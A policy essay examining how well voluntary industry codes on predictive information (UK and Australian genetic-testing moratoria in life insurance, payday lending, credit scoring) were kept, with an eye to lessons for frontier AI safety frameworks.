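# Voluntary industry codes on predictive information: their record in genetics, credit and advertising, and what it suggests for frontier AI safety frameworks

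## What are these codes, and how can their record be judged?

A voluntary code is a published set of limits that an industry or company places on itself without a statute requiring it. Industry Canada's *Voluntary Codes* (1998) lists codes of practice, guidelines and voluntary initiatives among the names for such documents. Insurers, advertising networks and credit bureaus (companies that collect people's borrowing records and sell reports or scores based on them) have all written codes limiting their own use of predictive information. Predictive information means data or test results that a firm uses to estimate a person's future health, payments or behaviour.

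A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. AI companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily and revise them often. The genetics, credit and advertising industries did the same with their codes, which are old enough for outsiders to see how well companies kept their promises.

### Why firms want the information, and whom it can hurt

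A firm that can predict who will fall ill, miss payments or give in to an offer can set prices and target its marketing better than a rival that cannot. The people it makes predictions about may pay more, or get no offer at all, because of something that may never happen.

A healthy person applying for life insurance may have had a genetic test showing the variant that causes Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. An insurer that sees the result will expect an early claim and will want to charge far more or decline the application. The harm can begin before anyone applies. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), a review of the British arrangements, cites accounts of some people putting off predictive tests because they worry about insurance, though this evidence is so far anecdotal.

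In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the credit card company CompuCredit cut customers' credit limits using a behavioural score it had not disclosed. Paying a marriage counsellor, a pawnshop or a tyre-retreading shop counted against the cardholder. Sometimes the new limit was below what the customer already owed, and CompuCredit then charged a fee for exceeding it. The company settled these and other allegations that December without admitting a violation. The FTC expected the settlement to return more than $114 million to customers' accounts (*Subprime Credit Card Marketer to Provide at Least $114 Million*, 2008).

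Behavioural advertising, which chooses advertisements for people based on records of their online activity, depends on similar guesses. The Markup's *From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) analysed a list of 650,000 ready-made audiences from Microsoft's advertising platform Xandr, including the two groups in its title. In Britain, a problem gambler sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming, arguing that its tracking and targeted marketing made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. He won at first, but the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) and sent the case back, so the question of liability is still open.

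### Underwriting and adverse selection

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover an applicant, at what price and on what terms. For life insurance and similar products, it generally happens once, at the start. The UK government points out that claims may follow as much as 50 years later, and that under most policies the insurer cannot change the terms in the meantime. The insurer therefore usually cannot adjust for information it missed at the start.

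This is why insurers worry about adverse selection, in which people who know they are at high risk buy more insurance than the insurer has priced for. RAND's *Assessing the Impact of Developments in Genetic Testing on Insurers' Risk Exposure* explains that genetic tests can make this worse if people at high genetic risk are more likely to apply and keep their results to themselves.

Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024), in *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, estimate the size of the problem using data from UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 people. Suppose a man buys a policy at 35 that pays $100,000 if he develops prostate cancer by 65. Insurers sort men into classes by health, lifestyle and family history and charge everyone in a class the same price. The average risk in the standard class is about 5.2%, so the insurer needs roughly $5,200 from each man to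 cover claims, leaving aside interest and expenses. Suppose also that every man, but not the insurer, knows his genetic score, which adds up the small effects of a million or more genetic variants. With today's scores, a man at the 20th percentile of predicted risk in the class has a 2.1% risk, and a man at the 80th percentile has a 7.7% risk. The policy is worth about $2,100 to the first man and $7,700 to the second, but both are charged the same price. If the low-risk men leave, the average risk among those who stay goes up, the price rises, and the policy becomes a bad deal for the men with the next-lowest risk.

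Their measure of this pressure is the "implicit tax", a concept they take from the economist Nathaniel Hendren. It is the extra a buyer would pay, relative to a fair price for their own risk, if only people at that risk or higher bought the policy. Writing r for the buyer's own risk and m for the average risk of everyone at r or above, the tax is

t(r) = [m / (1 − m)] ÷ [r / (1 − r)] − 1.

The tax is 60% for the man four-fifths of the way up the class. Hendren estimated the smallest such tax among the lower four-fifths of risks at 7–35% in functioning insurance markets and 43–83% in collapsed ones.

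Prostate cancer is one of the worse cases, and the calculation assumes that every buyer knows their score. In most of the contracts that Azevedo and colleagues modelled, today's scores produce less selection than Hendren found in collapsed markets, but the scores they expect in future would match or exceed that level in every contract. Few people have taken such tests. Ignoring genetic results has therefore cost insurers fairly little, so a good record of keeping that promise is only modest evidence of what they would do if it became expensive.

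### From company policy to statute

The word "code" is a poor guide to what a document does. Terry (2022), in *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework*, found it used for everything from statements of ethics with no enforcement to legislation. It is more useful to ask who can change the rules and who can act on a breach.

A company policy, such as a frontier AI safety framework, covers one firm, and that firm can rewrite it alone. An industry code covers every firm that signs, usually through a trade association, so changing it requires some agreement among competitors. The usual problem is that some firms don't sign. Australia's franchisors adopted a code in 1993 that the government praised as the most progressive in the world. About 65% of franchise systems joined, but the code failed within three years because of poor coverage, weak content and quarrels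 on its governing council.

Some codes are agreements between industry and government. The British code on genetic testing is one, made by the government and the Association of British Insurers (ABI), the trade body, without a statute to back it. Insurers still must apply to the government to add a test to the list they may ask about, and the government has at least four experts review the case. Terry would abolish this middle category, since in his view a code either is law, is backed by law, or is not law. That seems right as a legal classification, but it is less helpful for tracking a promise over twenty years, because an industry that needs a minister's consent to loosen its rules is in a different position from one that needs a committee vote.

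A regulator can also make a code binding. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) cites an American toy safety standard that the industry's association wrote in 1976 and the Consumer Product Safety Commission made mandatory in 2012. Elsewhere, financial firms must join a scheme to get an operating licence. A statute comes from a legislature and binds firms whether or not they agreed to it. For example, the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars health insurers from using genetic information.

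Firms choose whether to adopt a voluntary code, but they cannot always ignore it afterwards. Australian banks wrote their code into customers' contracts. In a customer dispute that reached court, National Australia Bank first argued that the code had no legal effect, but later conceded that it was contractually binding. Terry notes that a firm may also face an action for misleading conduct if it falsely claims to follow a code.

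### Recording what happened to a code

The record of each code has four parts: its start, its revisions, the evidence on compliance, and its present state.

The date from which compliance is measured needs care, as the example of Britain's payday lenders shows. These lenders make small, short-term, expensive loans. In July 2012 their trade associations, representing 90% of the market, announced a customer charter and additions to their codes, which lenders put into effect that November. Measuring compliance from the announcement would include four months when lenders had not yet committed to comply.

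Revisions can tighten a code (add to what signatories must do), loosen it, or clarify it. Under the British genetics code, insurers may ask for one predictive test result, for Huntington's disease, and only when the life cover applied for exceeds £500,000. Raising that sum would tighten the code, and adding a second disease would loosen it. Clarifications need a closer look because changing a definition can also tighten or loosen a code. The British code restricts predictive tests, which are taken by people without symptoms, far more than diagnostic tests, which confirm or rule out a suspected illness. If a revision reclassified some predictive tests as diagnostic, insurers could use more results even though the wording of the main promise stayed the same. A new title may change little. The UK government treats the present code as the sixth version of one long-standing agreement, although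 an earlier version was called the "Concordat and moratorium" (a moratorium is a promise not to use a kind of information for a stated period or until further notice).

A code may be in force, lapsed, absorbed into law or replaced by a statute. An absorbed code stays in use, but a law or regulator makes some or all of it binding, as happened with the toy standard. A replaced code is no longer the main rule on its subject because a statute has taken over. A code's status doesn't show whether it worked, since a code can stay in force for decades because nobody checks it, and a legislature can replace one that firms were following.

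### Evidence that firms kept their word

A code counts as honoured if evidence beyond the signatories' own word indicates that they did what it required. The kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are the industry's own report, complaint counts, surveys of the people affected, outside tests, and official investigation. Evidence is weaker the more easily it could look good while signatories were breaking the code.

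Firms that report on themselves have an interest in a favourable result, but governments rely on them for much of what they know. Under the British genetics code, for example, insurers monitor their own compliance and pass the figures to the ABI. General studies of self-regulation can have the same weakness. The OECD drew on 23 case studies, most of them without independent evaluation, and left out areas where self-regulation had not worked.

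The payday code allows a direct comparison of lenders' and customers' accounts, because the lenders had agreed to a review at the start. *An Evaluative Framework For Voluntary Codes* (2000), from Canada's Office of Consumer Affairs, recommends building evaluation into a code's terms early. Britain's Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS) surveyed both groups for the review. In BIS's *Making Consumer Credit Markets Fairer* (2013), 69% of lenders said they checked whether a customer could afford it each time they extended a loan, but over 60% of customers said the lender did not appear to have checked. Officials concluded that self-regulation was not working effectively. By then the government was already preparing to move consumer credit regulation to a new regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. BIS's *Payday industry not meeting voluntary codes* (2013) gives the date of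 the transfer as April 2014.

But the customers were not necessarily right. As BIS acknowledged, a borrower might not know that a check had taken place, and the 44 lenders and roughly 4,000 customers who answered online may not have been typical. Surveys about genetics and insurance have the same difficulty. *Genetic discrimination and life insurance* (Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard, 2013) reviewed 33 studies and found that 25 had not independently confirmed the incidents they reported. In one of them, almost all the people who said an insurer had refused them because of their genes described ordinary insurance practice when asked for details. Still, four of the eight studies that did verify their cases concluded that discrimination was real and worrying, compared with ten of the 25 that did not. Eight studies are too few to show much more than that the concern remained after cases were checked.

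An outside test doesn't rely on anyone's memory. A researcher can send in paired applications that differ in a single fact, or opt out of tracking (actively refuse a use of data that otherwise happens by default) and record what the website does. This method covers only what an outsider can trigger and observe. An official investigator with legal powers can demand internal documents. For example, the FTC's complaint against CompuCredit lists eight kinds of merchant that lowered a customer's score, which cardholders could not have worked out themselves. But investigators look where they already suspect trouble, so their cases are much better evidence that a breach occurred than of how common breaches are. If a case settles, the allegations also remain untested in court.

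Complaint counts need the most caution because they look like hard data. The UK government is reassured that only five complaints were counted in 2024. But people can complain only if they notice that something went wrong, and Joly and colleagues point out that an insurer could process an application slowly or leave calls unanswered until the applicant gave up without realising why.

Suppose two insurers have promised to ignore predictive genetic test results, and each receives 100 applications a year from people with such a result in their medical file. Insurer A uses the result against 40 of them. Its letters mention only "medical history", so only four of the 40 suspect the reason, and one of them complains. Insurer B uses the result against five people by mistake, but it explains every decision, and three complain. The published figures show one complaint against A and three against B,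 although A broke its promise eight times as often.

The number of complaints equals breaches × share who notice × share of those who complain, which gives 40 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 1 for A and 5 × 1 × 0.60 = 3 for B. The public sees only the number of complaints. Without an estimate of how many people notice, a single complaint is equally consistent with one breach and with forty, and A could reduce its count to zero by writing vaguer letters, without changing any of its decisions.

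## Did British insurers keep their promises on genetic tests?

British insurers broke an early undertaking on genetic tests, at least as ministers understood it, but they appear to have kept the stricter promise that replaced it in November 2001. The evidence of the breach is stronger than the evidence of later compliance. Insurers admitted to Parliament that they were using unapproved tests, and companies seldom invent embarrassing admissions. Most of the evidence on their later conduct also comes from insurers, but it is favourable to them.

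### The first code and the approval committee

In 1995 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended giving insurers one year to propose rules on genetic information that Parliament could accept, with legislation to follow if they failed. The government rejected the idea, according to *Genetics and insurance in the United Kingdom 1995–2010* (Thomas 2012). Insurers still feared that ministers would impose harsher rules if the industry did nothing, according to *Genetics and the British insurance industry* (Cook 1999). The ABI appointed a genetics adviser and set up a committee to write a code. The committee included some outsiders with legal and ethical expertise.

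The code came into force in January 1998. Morrison, Steel and colleagues (1999) list its principles. Insurers promised not to require anyone to take a genetic test, but they could still ask for results that applicants already had and charge more because of them. The one exception was life insurance of up to £100,000 tied to a new mortgage on the applicant's own home. Insurers could take account of a result only once the test had been shown to be reliable and relevant. Chief executives had to show each year how their companies had complied, and an independent tribunal would hear unresolved complaints.

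This did not restrict insurers much. Lynne Jones, an MP who sat on the Science and Technology Committee throughout these years, later called the code weak and ineffective. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, records her view that the ABI had based it on what all its members would accept.

In December 1997 a government advisory body, the Human Genetics Advisory Commission, recommended that insurers stop using genetic test results for at least two years. Ministers declined, and in April 1999 set up the Genetics and Insurance Committee (GAIC) to decide which tests insurers could use. GAIC had to judge whether a test was technically sound, whether it gave reliable information about health, and whether that information was relevant to the price of insurance. It could not consider whether people would avoid useful tests for fear of the consequences.

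Government papers from the period, which Thomas obtained under freedom of information law, show that the ABI itself had suggested such a body. All of GAIC's first members with insurance expertise worked for insurance companies, and two of the first members were also helping the ABI prepare the applications that GAIC would judge. Even so, GAIC approved only one test, for Huntington's disease in life insurance, in late 2000. A few months later the minutes recorded continuing concern about the quality of the actuarial evidence behind that decision.

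### Which tests did insurers use without approval?

Insurers had not waited for GAIC to approve tests. In November 1998 the ABI published a list of ten tests that it considered reliable enough to use. They covered seven conditions, including Huntington's disease, inherited breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics charity, reported an early quarrel over this, apparently in 1999. Ministers believed that the industry had agreed the year before not to use a test until GAIC approved it. Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, wrote to the ABI demanding an explanation and making clear that the government was prepared to ban the practice by law. The ABI's head of life insurance defended the practice, replying that insurers had decided not to wait because nobody knew how long GAIC would take.

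The Science and Technology Committee returned to the subject and questioned Norwich Union, the Prudential and the Co-operative Insurance Society in early 2001. By then the ABI allowed its members to ask for the results of tests for Huntington's disease, early-onset Alzheimer's disease, and inherited breast and ovarian cancer, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic tests and insurance in the UK*. GAIC had approved only the Huntington's test. The insurers told MPs that the code gave them "flexible" rules for a fast-changing technology.

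The inquiry also found a good deal of confusion. Some companies used tests for all seven conditions, others used four tests, and one or two used only the approved test, according to Progress Educational Trust. Companies were sometimes unsure of their own policies. The ABI no longer considered four of its ten recommended tests reliable. The committee praised the Co-operative, Standard Life and Virgin Direct for choosing not to ask for any test results.

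The dispute peaked around the start of May 2001. Baroness Helena Kennedy, who chaired the government's new advisory body, the Human Genetics Commission, accused Norwich Union of breaking the industry's own code by using a breast cancer test that GAIC had not approved. Insurance Times reported that Sandy Raeburn, the ABI's genetics adviser and a member of GAIC, had given Norwich Union the go-ahead. Kennedy's commission declared that self-regulation had failed and called for legislation.

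Whether Norwich Union broke a promise depends on which version of the promise is used. Ministers described the 1998 agreement as requiring insurers to wait for approval, which Norwich Union had not done. But in March 2001 the health minister Yvette Cooper gave a looser definition, under which an insurer would be in breach if it asked about a condition for which GAIC had neither approved nor was considering a test (Hansard, 2001). The ABI had submitted its applications for the Alzheimer's, breast cancer and ovarian cancer tests in December 2000, so by Cooper's definition Norwich Union was free to ask about breast cancer that spring.

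This is a fair defence of one company but a weak defence of the industry. Any insurer still using the full list of seven conditions in 2001 was in breach even on Cooper's definition. The code had also limited insurers to tests of established reliability, and the ABI had recommended four tests that it later gave up on. In October 2001 the government agreed with MPs that insurers had been wrong to use results before GAIC approved the tests. The health minister, Jacqui Smith, declined to promise compensation to people who had paid higher premiums as a result.

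### From a £300,000 offer to an open-ended Code

The ABI conceded quickly once legislation looked likely. In April 2001 the Science and Technology Committee called for a moratorium of at least two years on the use of all positive test results, enforced by law if insurers would not cooperate. Mary Francis, the ABI's director general, at first said insurers could not "lightly ignore" information that an applicant was at significantly higher risk (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2001), but within weeks she offered a moratorium of her own.

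In a Commons debate the following October, Jones said the limit in that offer was £100,000, while another committee member, Brian Iddon, said it was £300,000. Francis's letter to Kennedy, which Insurance Journal quoted at the time, shows that Iddon was right. She described the £100,000 limit as part of the existing code, where it applied only to life insurance linked to a mortgage, and proposed to extend the moratorium "to cover all classes of insurance up to £300,000".

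That offer lasted about six months. In October 2001 the government and the ABI agreed a five-year moratorium with a higher limit for life insurance, starting on 1 November. Above the limits, insurers could use only tests that GAIC had approved, which in practice meant the Huntington's test for life cover. The ABI said about 97% of new policies fell below the limits.

| Date | Rule on predictive test results |
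|---|---|
| January 1998 | Insurers may use existing results, except for life cover up to £100,000 tied to a new mortgage |
| May 2001 | No use of results for any type of policy up to £300,000 |
| November 2001 | No use for life cover up to £500,000 or other cover up to £300,000; above that, approved tests only; to run until 2006 |
| By 2007 | Same limits for life and critical illness cover, extended to November 2011 |
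| April 2011 | Extended to 2017 |
| October 2018 | New Code with no expiry date and a review every three years |

The 2001 agreement had more enforcement procedures than the first code. An unhappy applicant could complain to the company, then to the ABI, then to GAIC, and finally to an independent tribunal that could impose unlimited fines. Ministers also kept threatening to legislate. Lord Hunt, answering for the government in the Lords, said it would if necessary enforce the moratorium by law if there was "serious and persistent non-compliance" (Hansard). The agreement itself had no legal force, and a later version, the Concordat, stated this expressly.

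GAIC never ruled on the three applications from December 2000, and the ABI eventually withdrew them. For years the minutes recorded that insurers intended to resubmit, but they never did. GAIC ran out of work, and the government disbanded it in 2009. The UK government has received no application to add a test in more than 20 years.

The 2018 Code is open-ended, so insurers have to take the first step, in public, if they want to use more tests. The moratorium it replaced had an end date and would lapse unless both sides renewed it, which gave insurers a regular chance to ask for better terms.

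The £500,000 threshold has become a looser limit since 2001 because it has stayed the same while prices and house values have risen. In 2024, 93% of new life policies fell below it. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 97% recorded in 2001, which covered more than life insurance, but inflation must have pushed some policies above the threshold. For now this matters only to people who have taken a predictive test for Huntington's disease.

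### Evidence of how insurers behaved

The best-known survey of British applicants predates all of these promises. *Genetic discrimination in life insurance* (Low, King and Wilkie, *British Medical Journal*, 1998) reports on questionnaires that the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, sent in 1996 to 1,000 members of each of seven support groups for families with genetic disorders. Of those, 53% replied. For comparison, a market research company put similar questions to 1,033 members of the general public.

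Among people who had applied for life insurance, 33.4% of the support group members reported problems (723 of 2,167), against 5% of the public (39 of 736). On its own this shows little, because many of the support group members were ill, and insurers charge ill people more for reasons that have nothing to do with genetic tests. Low and colleagues therefore picked out 533 applicants whose genes gave an insurer no reason to charge extra:

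- Healthy carriers of conditions such as cystic fibrosis, who can pass on the gene but will not develop the disease. Of these, 28 of 264 reported problems (11%).
- Healthy people from families with Huntington's disease or a similar late-onset condition who had not inherited the gene. Of these, 27 of 59 reported problems (46%).
- Parents of a child whose condition came from a new mutation, which the parents did not have. Of these, 16 of 210 reported problems (8%).

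The total is 71 of 533, or 13%. Thirteen of the cystic fibrosis carriers said insurers had turned them down outright, apparently because the insurers mistook them for patients. Low and colleagues found no clear pattern in the refusals and concluded that insurers were making mistakes, not following a policy of discrimination.

The survey recorded what people believed had happened, and Joly and colleagues list it among the studies that did not verify their cases. Applicants with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. The 46% figure comes from only 59 people, some of whom may have applied before they had a negative test result to show. Still, the survey gives a useful picture of the years before the first code. Repeating it after 2001 would have helped show whether the moratorium changed anything, but the review by Joly and colleagues, which covers studies up to 2012, lists no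 repeat.

There is little other outside evidence. Iddon told the Commons that a March 2000 survey by the Alzheimer's Society had found ABI members often breaching the first code. For the later period, *Predictive genetic testing for BRCA1/2 in a UK clinical cohort*, a 2007 follow-up study of people tested for inherited breast and ovarian cancer risk, cites an earlier finding that 20% of women with a harmful variant reported insurance problems in the year after their test. That doesn't establish a breach, because women who take this test usually have relatives with cancer, and insurers have always been free to ask about family history.

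The official figures come from the insurers themselves. Insurers received 8,281 genetic test results in 2024, up from 3,629 in 2011. The 2024 total included 5,013 diagnostic results, which insurers may use, 2,700 predictive results, and 568 of another or unknown type. The government and the ABI describe compliance as high, and the companies resolved all five of that year's complaints with the customers.

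Insurers may ask for almost none of the 2,700 predictive results in these figures, so nearly all must have arrived without a request that the Code allows. The Code requires insurers to ignore such a result unless it helps the applicant, for example by showing that someone with a worrying family history has not inherited the gene. But the published data don't show how many results helped an applicant, how many the insurers ignored, or whether any counted against someone. An auditor could find out by sampling the files and comparing each price with the price for a similar applicant who had sent no result.

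Thomas pointed out this weakness in 2012, warning that insurers could bring in genetic discrimination gradually and covertly because they don't have to say when a premium is higher for a genetic reason. He had no evidence that they were doing so. He also counted news items that mentioned "genetics and insurance", and found 140 in 2001 and eight in 2009. The fall suggests there was no second scandal on the scale of Norwich Union's, although well-hidden breaches would not have made the news either. It seems more likely than not that insurers have kept the promise, mainly because they had so little to gain by breaking it.

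### Why the promise was cheap

Few insurers expected this in the 1990s. Thomas quotes a medical consultant to an insurance company who wrote in 1996 that, if insurers lost the argument over genetics, "the industry as we know it can no longer survive". Insurers feared that people with bad test results would buy huge policies at ordinary prices.

Thomas doubts that many people would treat over-insurance as an investment, because each buyer would probably lose the whole premium. Suppose an insurer prices a ten-year life policy on a 2% chance of death, but the buyer knows from a private test result that the true chance is 6%. A premium of £10,000 then buys £500,000 of cover, with an expected payout of £30,000. That is a bargain on average, but the buyer has a 94% chance of getting nothing back. Someone who could place the same bet on 1,000 separate lives would be almost certain to profit, but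 an individual can place it only once.

The example is convincing about speculators, but less so about people who are simply cautious. A parent who learns that their risk of dying has tripled has good reason to buy more cover at the old price, or to keep a policy they would otherwise have dropped, and they need not think of it as a bet.

The small number of people with test results supports Thomas's case more strongly. Norwich Union told MPs that about 50 of its 150,000 applications in 2000 had involved genetic test data. If all 50 applicants had a 6% risk of death and the insurer ignored their results and assumed 2%, it would underestimate expected deaths by two out of a total of about 3,000. It would need to raise its prices by less than 0.1% to make up the difference. Even if each of the 50 bought ten times the normal cover, the increase would be only about 0.7%.

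Detailed actuarial models produced similar results. Thomas cites a 2011 synthesis by Macdonald and Yu, who found that restrictions on genetic information would cost insurers more than 1% of premiums only in the most extreme cases. For comparison, the six best quotes available to one British customer for the same life policy typically differed by 20% or more, and the price of critical illness cover, which pays out on diagnosis of a serious disease, rose by more than 50% in 2003 after two large reinsurers left the market.

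Thomas also disputes that adverse selection is always bad for the public. He imagines 1,000 people, of whom 800 have a 1% risk of death and 200 have a 4% risk, so that 16 die in a year. If insurers use test results and half of each group buys cover, insurance pays out on eight of the 16 deaths. If insurers can't use the results and must charge everyone the same price, some low-risk people leave and some high-risk people join, so that 300 and 150 are insured. Fewer people have policies, but insurance now covers nine deaths. If the higher price drives out many more people, leaving 200 and 125, it covers only seven. A ban can help or harm, depending on how strongly each group responds to the price.

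Insurers may have had reasons besides cost to stop applying for approval. GAIC had demanded better evidence for genetic tests than insurers had for many of their other practices. Thomas suggests that insurers feared they would have to meet the same standard in the rest of their underwriting. If so, the approval process unintentionally protected the moratorium by discouraging applications.

### Better tests, and predictions without a test

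All of this depends on few people holding results that tell them much about their future health, which was true in 2000 but is becoming less so. Our Future Health, a British research programme that plans to offer its participants disease risk scores, had signed up more than 2.5 million people by June 2025 and aims for 5 million. Insurers have promised to ignore results that people obtain only through research. The National Health Service also plans to try out scores that combine genetic, lifestyle and medical data, at first for heart disease. If millions of people come to know their scores, the estimates by Azevedo and colleagues for future scores will be a better guide than the calculation for Norwich Union's 50 applicants.

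In the 2025 review, the government and the ABI describe health and life insurers as concerned about adverse selection in the longer term, but the industry as largely content with its present protection. The ABI's Charlie Campbell told Health & Protection, a trade publication, that research commissioned by the association gave no immediate cause for concern. If that changes, the Code lets insurers apply for permission to use another test. How they and the government handled the first such application would be better evidence of the Code's strength than 20 years without one.

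The government published the review on 5 March 2026 and promised to ask a group of experts to reconsider the definitions of predictive and diagnostic tests. It also promised to amend the Code to make clear that research and ethical considerations count when an insurer applies to add a test, to revise the consumer guide with the ABI, and to gather evidence on whether worries about insurance put people off testing. According to the UK government, an updated Code followed on 19 March. The review left the financial limits and the Huntington's exception unchanged. The exception may not last, because the case for it would be weaker if the disease became treatable. In September 2025 the company uniQure announced that an experimental gene therapy had slowed Huntington's by an average of 75% over three years in an early trial.

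The work on definitions could matter most, since insurers may use diagnostic results freely. When the government asked for views in 2023, it received only 57 responses, but over 70% of respondents said they could not confidently classify some tests as diagnostic or predictive. *The changing landscape of genetics and insurance in the UK* (Centre for Personalised Medicine, 2024) summarises a May 2024 workshop where doctors, patient groups, officials and insurers discussed the strain on the present rules.

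A definition of a genetic test cannot cover predictions made without such a test. The review raises this problem. AI can already produce highly accurate health predictions from existing data, and the government accepts that this creates new questions about what counts as genetic information and how to protect such inferences. So far it has promised only to monitor developments.

The Code restricts insurers' use of genetic test results, but not their use of other information to predict the same risks. An insurer that used AI to infer a high risk of some inherited disease from an applicant's medical records would still comply with the Code, because it would not have asked for or used a genetic test result. Insurers have long inferred genetic risk from family history. In 2001 Iddon told the Commons, citing the Huntington's Disease Association, that close relatives of someone with the disease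 could pay as much as 300% extra without having taken any test. Family history can't distinguish a brother who inherited the gene from a sister who didn't. A model that could tell them apart would give insurers much of what they agreed to give up in 2001. The compliance figures wouldn't show this, because they count only test results and complaints about how insurers used them.

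## What became of insurers' genetic moratoria outside Britain?

Laws have replaced insurers' voluntary limits on genetic information in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, France and Sweden. Canada's Parliament legislated before the industry's promise could take effect, while Singapore still relies on an agreement between insurers and the government. Proven breaches seem to have had little to do with the move to legislation. Australia has the fullest record, and researchers there reported breaches but did not name any company. Their stronger complaint was that the moratorium left many people unprotected even when insurers followed it.

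### Australia's partial moratorium

Australian health insurers must charge everyone the same price for the same policy, so genetic tests can't affect what a customer pays. But the Disability Discrimination Act 1992 lets life insurers treat applicants differently because of a genetic risk if the insurers have data they can reasonably rely on. This exception applies to insurance against death, permanent disability, serious illness or injury ("trauma" cover) and loss of income.

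In 2018 a joint committee of the Australian Parliament warned that fear of insurers was keeping people out of genetic research. It urged the industry to adopt a ban on using predictive test results, modelled on Britain's. It also wanted permanent protection for anyone tested during the ban, and industry codes that a regulator would approve and enforce. *The Australian moratorium on genetics and life insurance* (Tiller, Lacaze and Otlowski, 2022) quotes these passages from the committee's report. The Australian Treasury's consultation paper, *Use of genetic testing results in life insurance underwriting* (2023), summarises the report more mildly, saying the committee asked the industry to assess how a moratorium would affect consumers.

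The government did not respond to the committee, but the Financial Services Council (FSC), then the life insurers' trade body, responded by announcing a moratorium in October 2018. It took effect on 1 July 2019 and was due to end in June 2024. Tiller, Lacaze and Otlowski suspect that the moratorium reduced the pressure on ministers to act.

Insurers promised not to ask for or use genetic test results below certain amounts of cover. Above those amounts they could ask for any result and use it if the 1992 Act allowed. The Treasury compared the limits with the average individual policy in December 2022:

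| Type of cover | Moratorium limit | Average policy | Limit as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | A$500,000 | A$713,959 | 70% |
| Permanent disability | A$500,000 | A$849,128 | 59% |
| Trauma or critical illness | A$200,000 | A$207,414 | 96% |
| Lost income, per month | A$4,000 | A$7,706 | 52% |

A few very large policies can raise an average, so these figures don't show that most policies exceeded the limits. But the limits were tighter than they look, because they applied to a person's total cover across all insurers, including group cover through a retirement fund. Someone who already had A$300,000 of death cover and applied for another A$300,000 was over the limit.

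An applicant who exceeded one limit also lost protection under the others. The *A-GLIMMER Interim Stakeholder Report* (2022) gives the example of a person who applies for income cover of A$5,000 a month and trauma cover of A$100,000. Because the income cover exceeds its limit, the insurer could use a genetic result to price both, even though the trauma cover is only half the permitted amount.

The FSC said its limits compared well with those in Germany and Switzerland. Tiller, Lacaze and Otlowski reply that both countries set their limits by statute, with criminal penalties. In Switzerland, a designated doctor receives the test result and tells the insurer only the applicant's risk group.

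The British Code, which the committee had recommended as a model, was much more protective. If a healthy woman with a harmful BRCA1 variant, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, applied for A$700,000 of life cover, an Australian insurer could ask for her genetic test result and charge her more. A British insurer would have to ignore the result whatever the size of the policy, because the Code's only exception is for Huntington's disease.

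The FSC had consulted on a draft with the Australian Genetic Non-Discrimination Working Group, which was made up of researchers and clinicians. The group raised nine issues, and the FSC accepted its position on three. It agreed to drop a question about whether applicants were planning a test, to cover every type of policy that insurers price by individual risk, and to extend the promise from predictive tests to all genetic tests. It rejected government oversight, higher limits, regular compliance reports and lasting protection for people tested during the moratorium.

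The industry later reversed itself on that last point. In 2022 it proposed to extend the moratorium only to June 2027. Otlowski, Tiller and Lacaze (2022), in *Submission to the FSC's Review of the Moratorium*, objected that any end date would leave people unsure how insurers might later treat a test taken now. In October 2022 the FSC removed the end date and promised not to penalise people later for tests they had taken before or during the moratorium. Both changes tightened the moratorium, but the financial limits stayed the same.

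On 1 July 2023 the moratorium became part of the Life Insurance Code of Practice. According to Melbourne Genomics (2023), this extended it from FSC members to every insurer that subscribed to the Code, and gave the Life Code Compliance Committee power to monitor it and impose sanctions. The FSC had said in 2018 that this committee would oversee the moratorium, but the committee did not gain that power until four years after the moratorium began.

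The committee was also fairly weak. By late 2022 it had imposed one sanction and had repeatedly asked for stronger powers. The 2023 Code let it order an insurer to make a payment to charity, which made a breach more costly but gave nothing to the applicant whom the insurer had wrongly refused.

A new trade body, the Council of Australian Life Insurers (CALI), took over the Code in September 2023. Its 19 members represented 99% of the life insurance market.

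### What A-GLIMMER measured

In June 2020 the government gave researchers at Monash University A$500,000 to study the moratorium. Their project, A-GLIMMER, surveyed or interviewed the people the moratorium was supposed to reassure and those who advised them.

| Group | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| People who had taken or been offered a test | Online survey, 367 people | 16% had heard of the moratorium |
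| People from the same survey, plus one other | Interviews, 27 people | Most thought the protection inadequate |
| Health professionals | Survey, 166 people, and follow-up interviews | 88% still worried about discrimination |
| General public | Survey, 1,060 people | 86% said insurers' use of results might or would put them off testing |
| Genetic researchers | Survey, about 60 people | 60% said insurance was a barrier to recruitment |
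| Financial advisers | Interviews, 8 people by August 2022 | Awareness of the moratorium was poor |

Not everyone surveyed answered every question. Several of the researchers had also campaigned for a ban through the Working Group. They disclosed this, and it doesn't invalidate their figures, but they were not neutral about what policy should follow.

*Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* (Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 367 people, run from October 2021 to February 2022. Participants were recruited mainly through patient groups, social media and professional newsletters. Only 54 of the 340 people who answered the question had heard of Australia's moratorium, and 42 of those 54 said it had not influenced their decision about testing.

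The low awareness is a serious problem for a code meant to make people less afraid of testing, because it can't reassure people who haven't heard of it. The finding about influence is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 71% of those who gave a test date had been tested before the moratorium began, when it could not have affected their decision.

Other parts of the project gave stronger evidence that insurance concerns deterred people from testing. Of 154 health professionals, 60 said patients were still delaying predictive tests because of insurance, and 27 said patients were declining them. They also reported a small improvement since 2019, and 110 of 144 said the moratorium had resolved some of their concerns. So the moratorium probably helped a little, mostly among people whose doctors knew about it.

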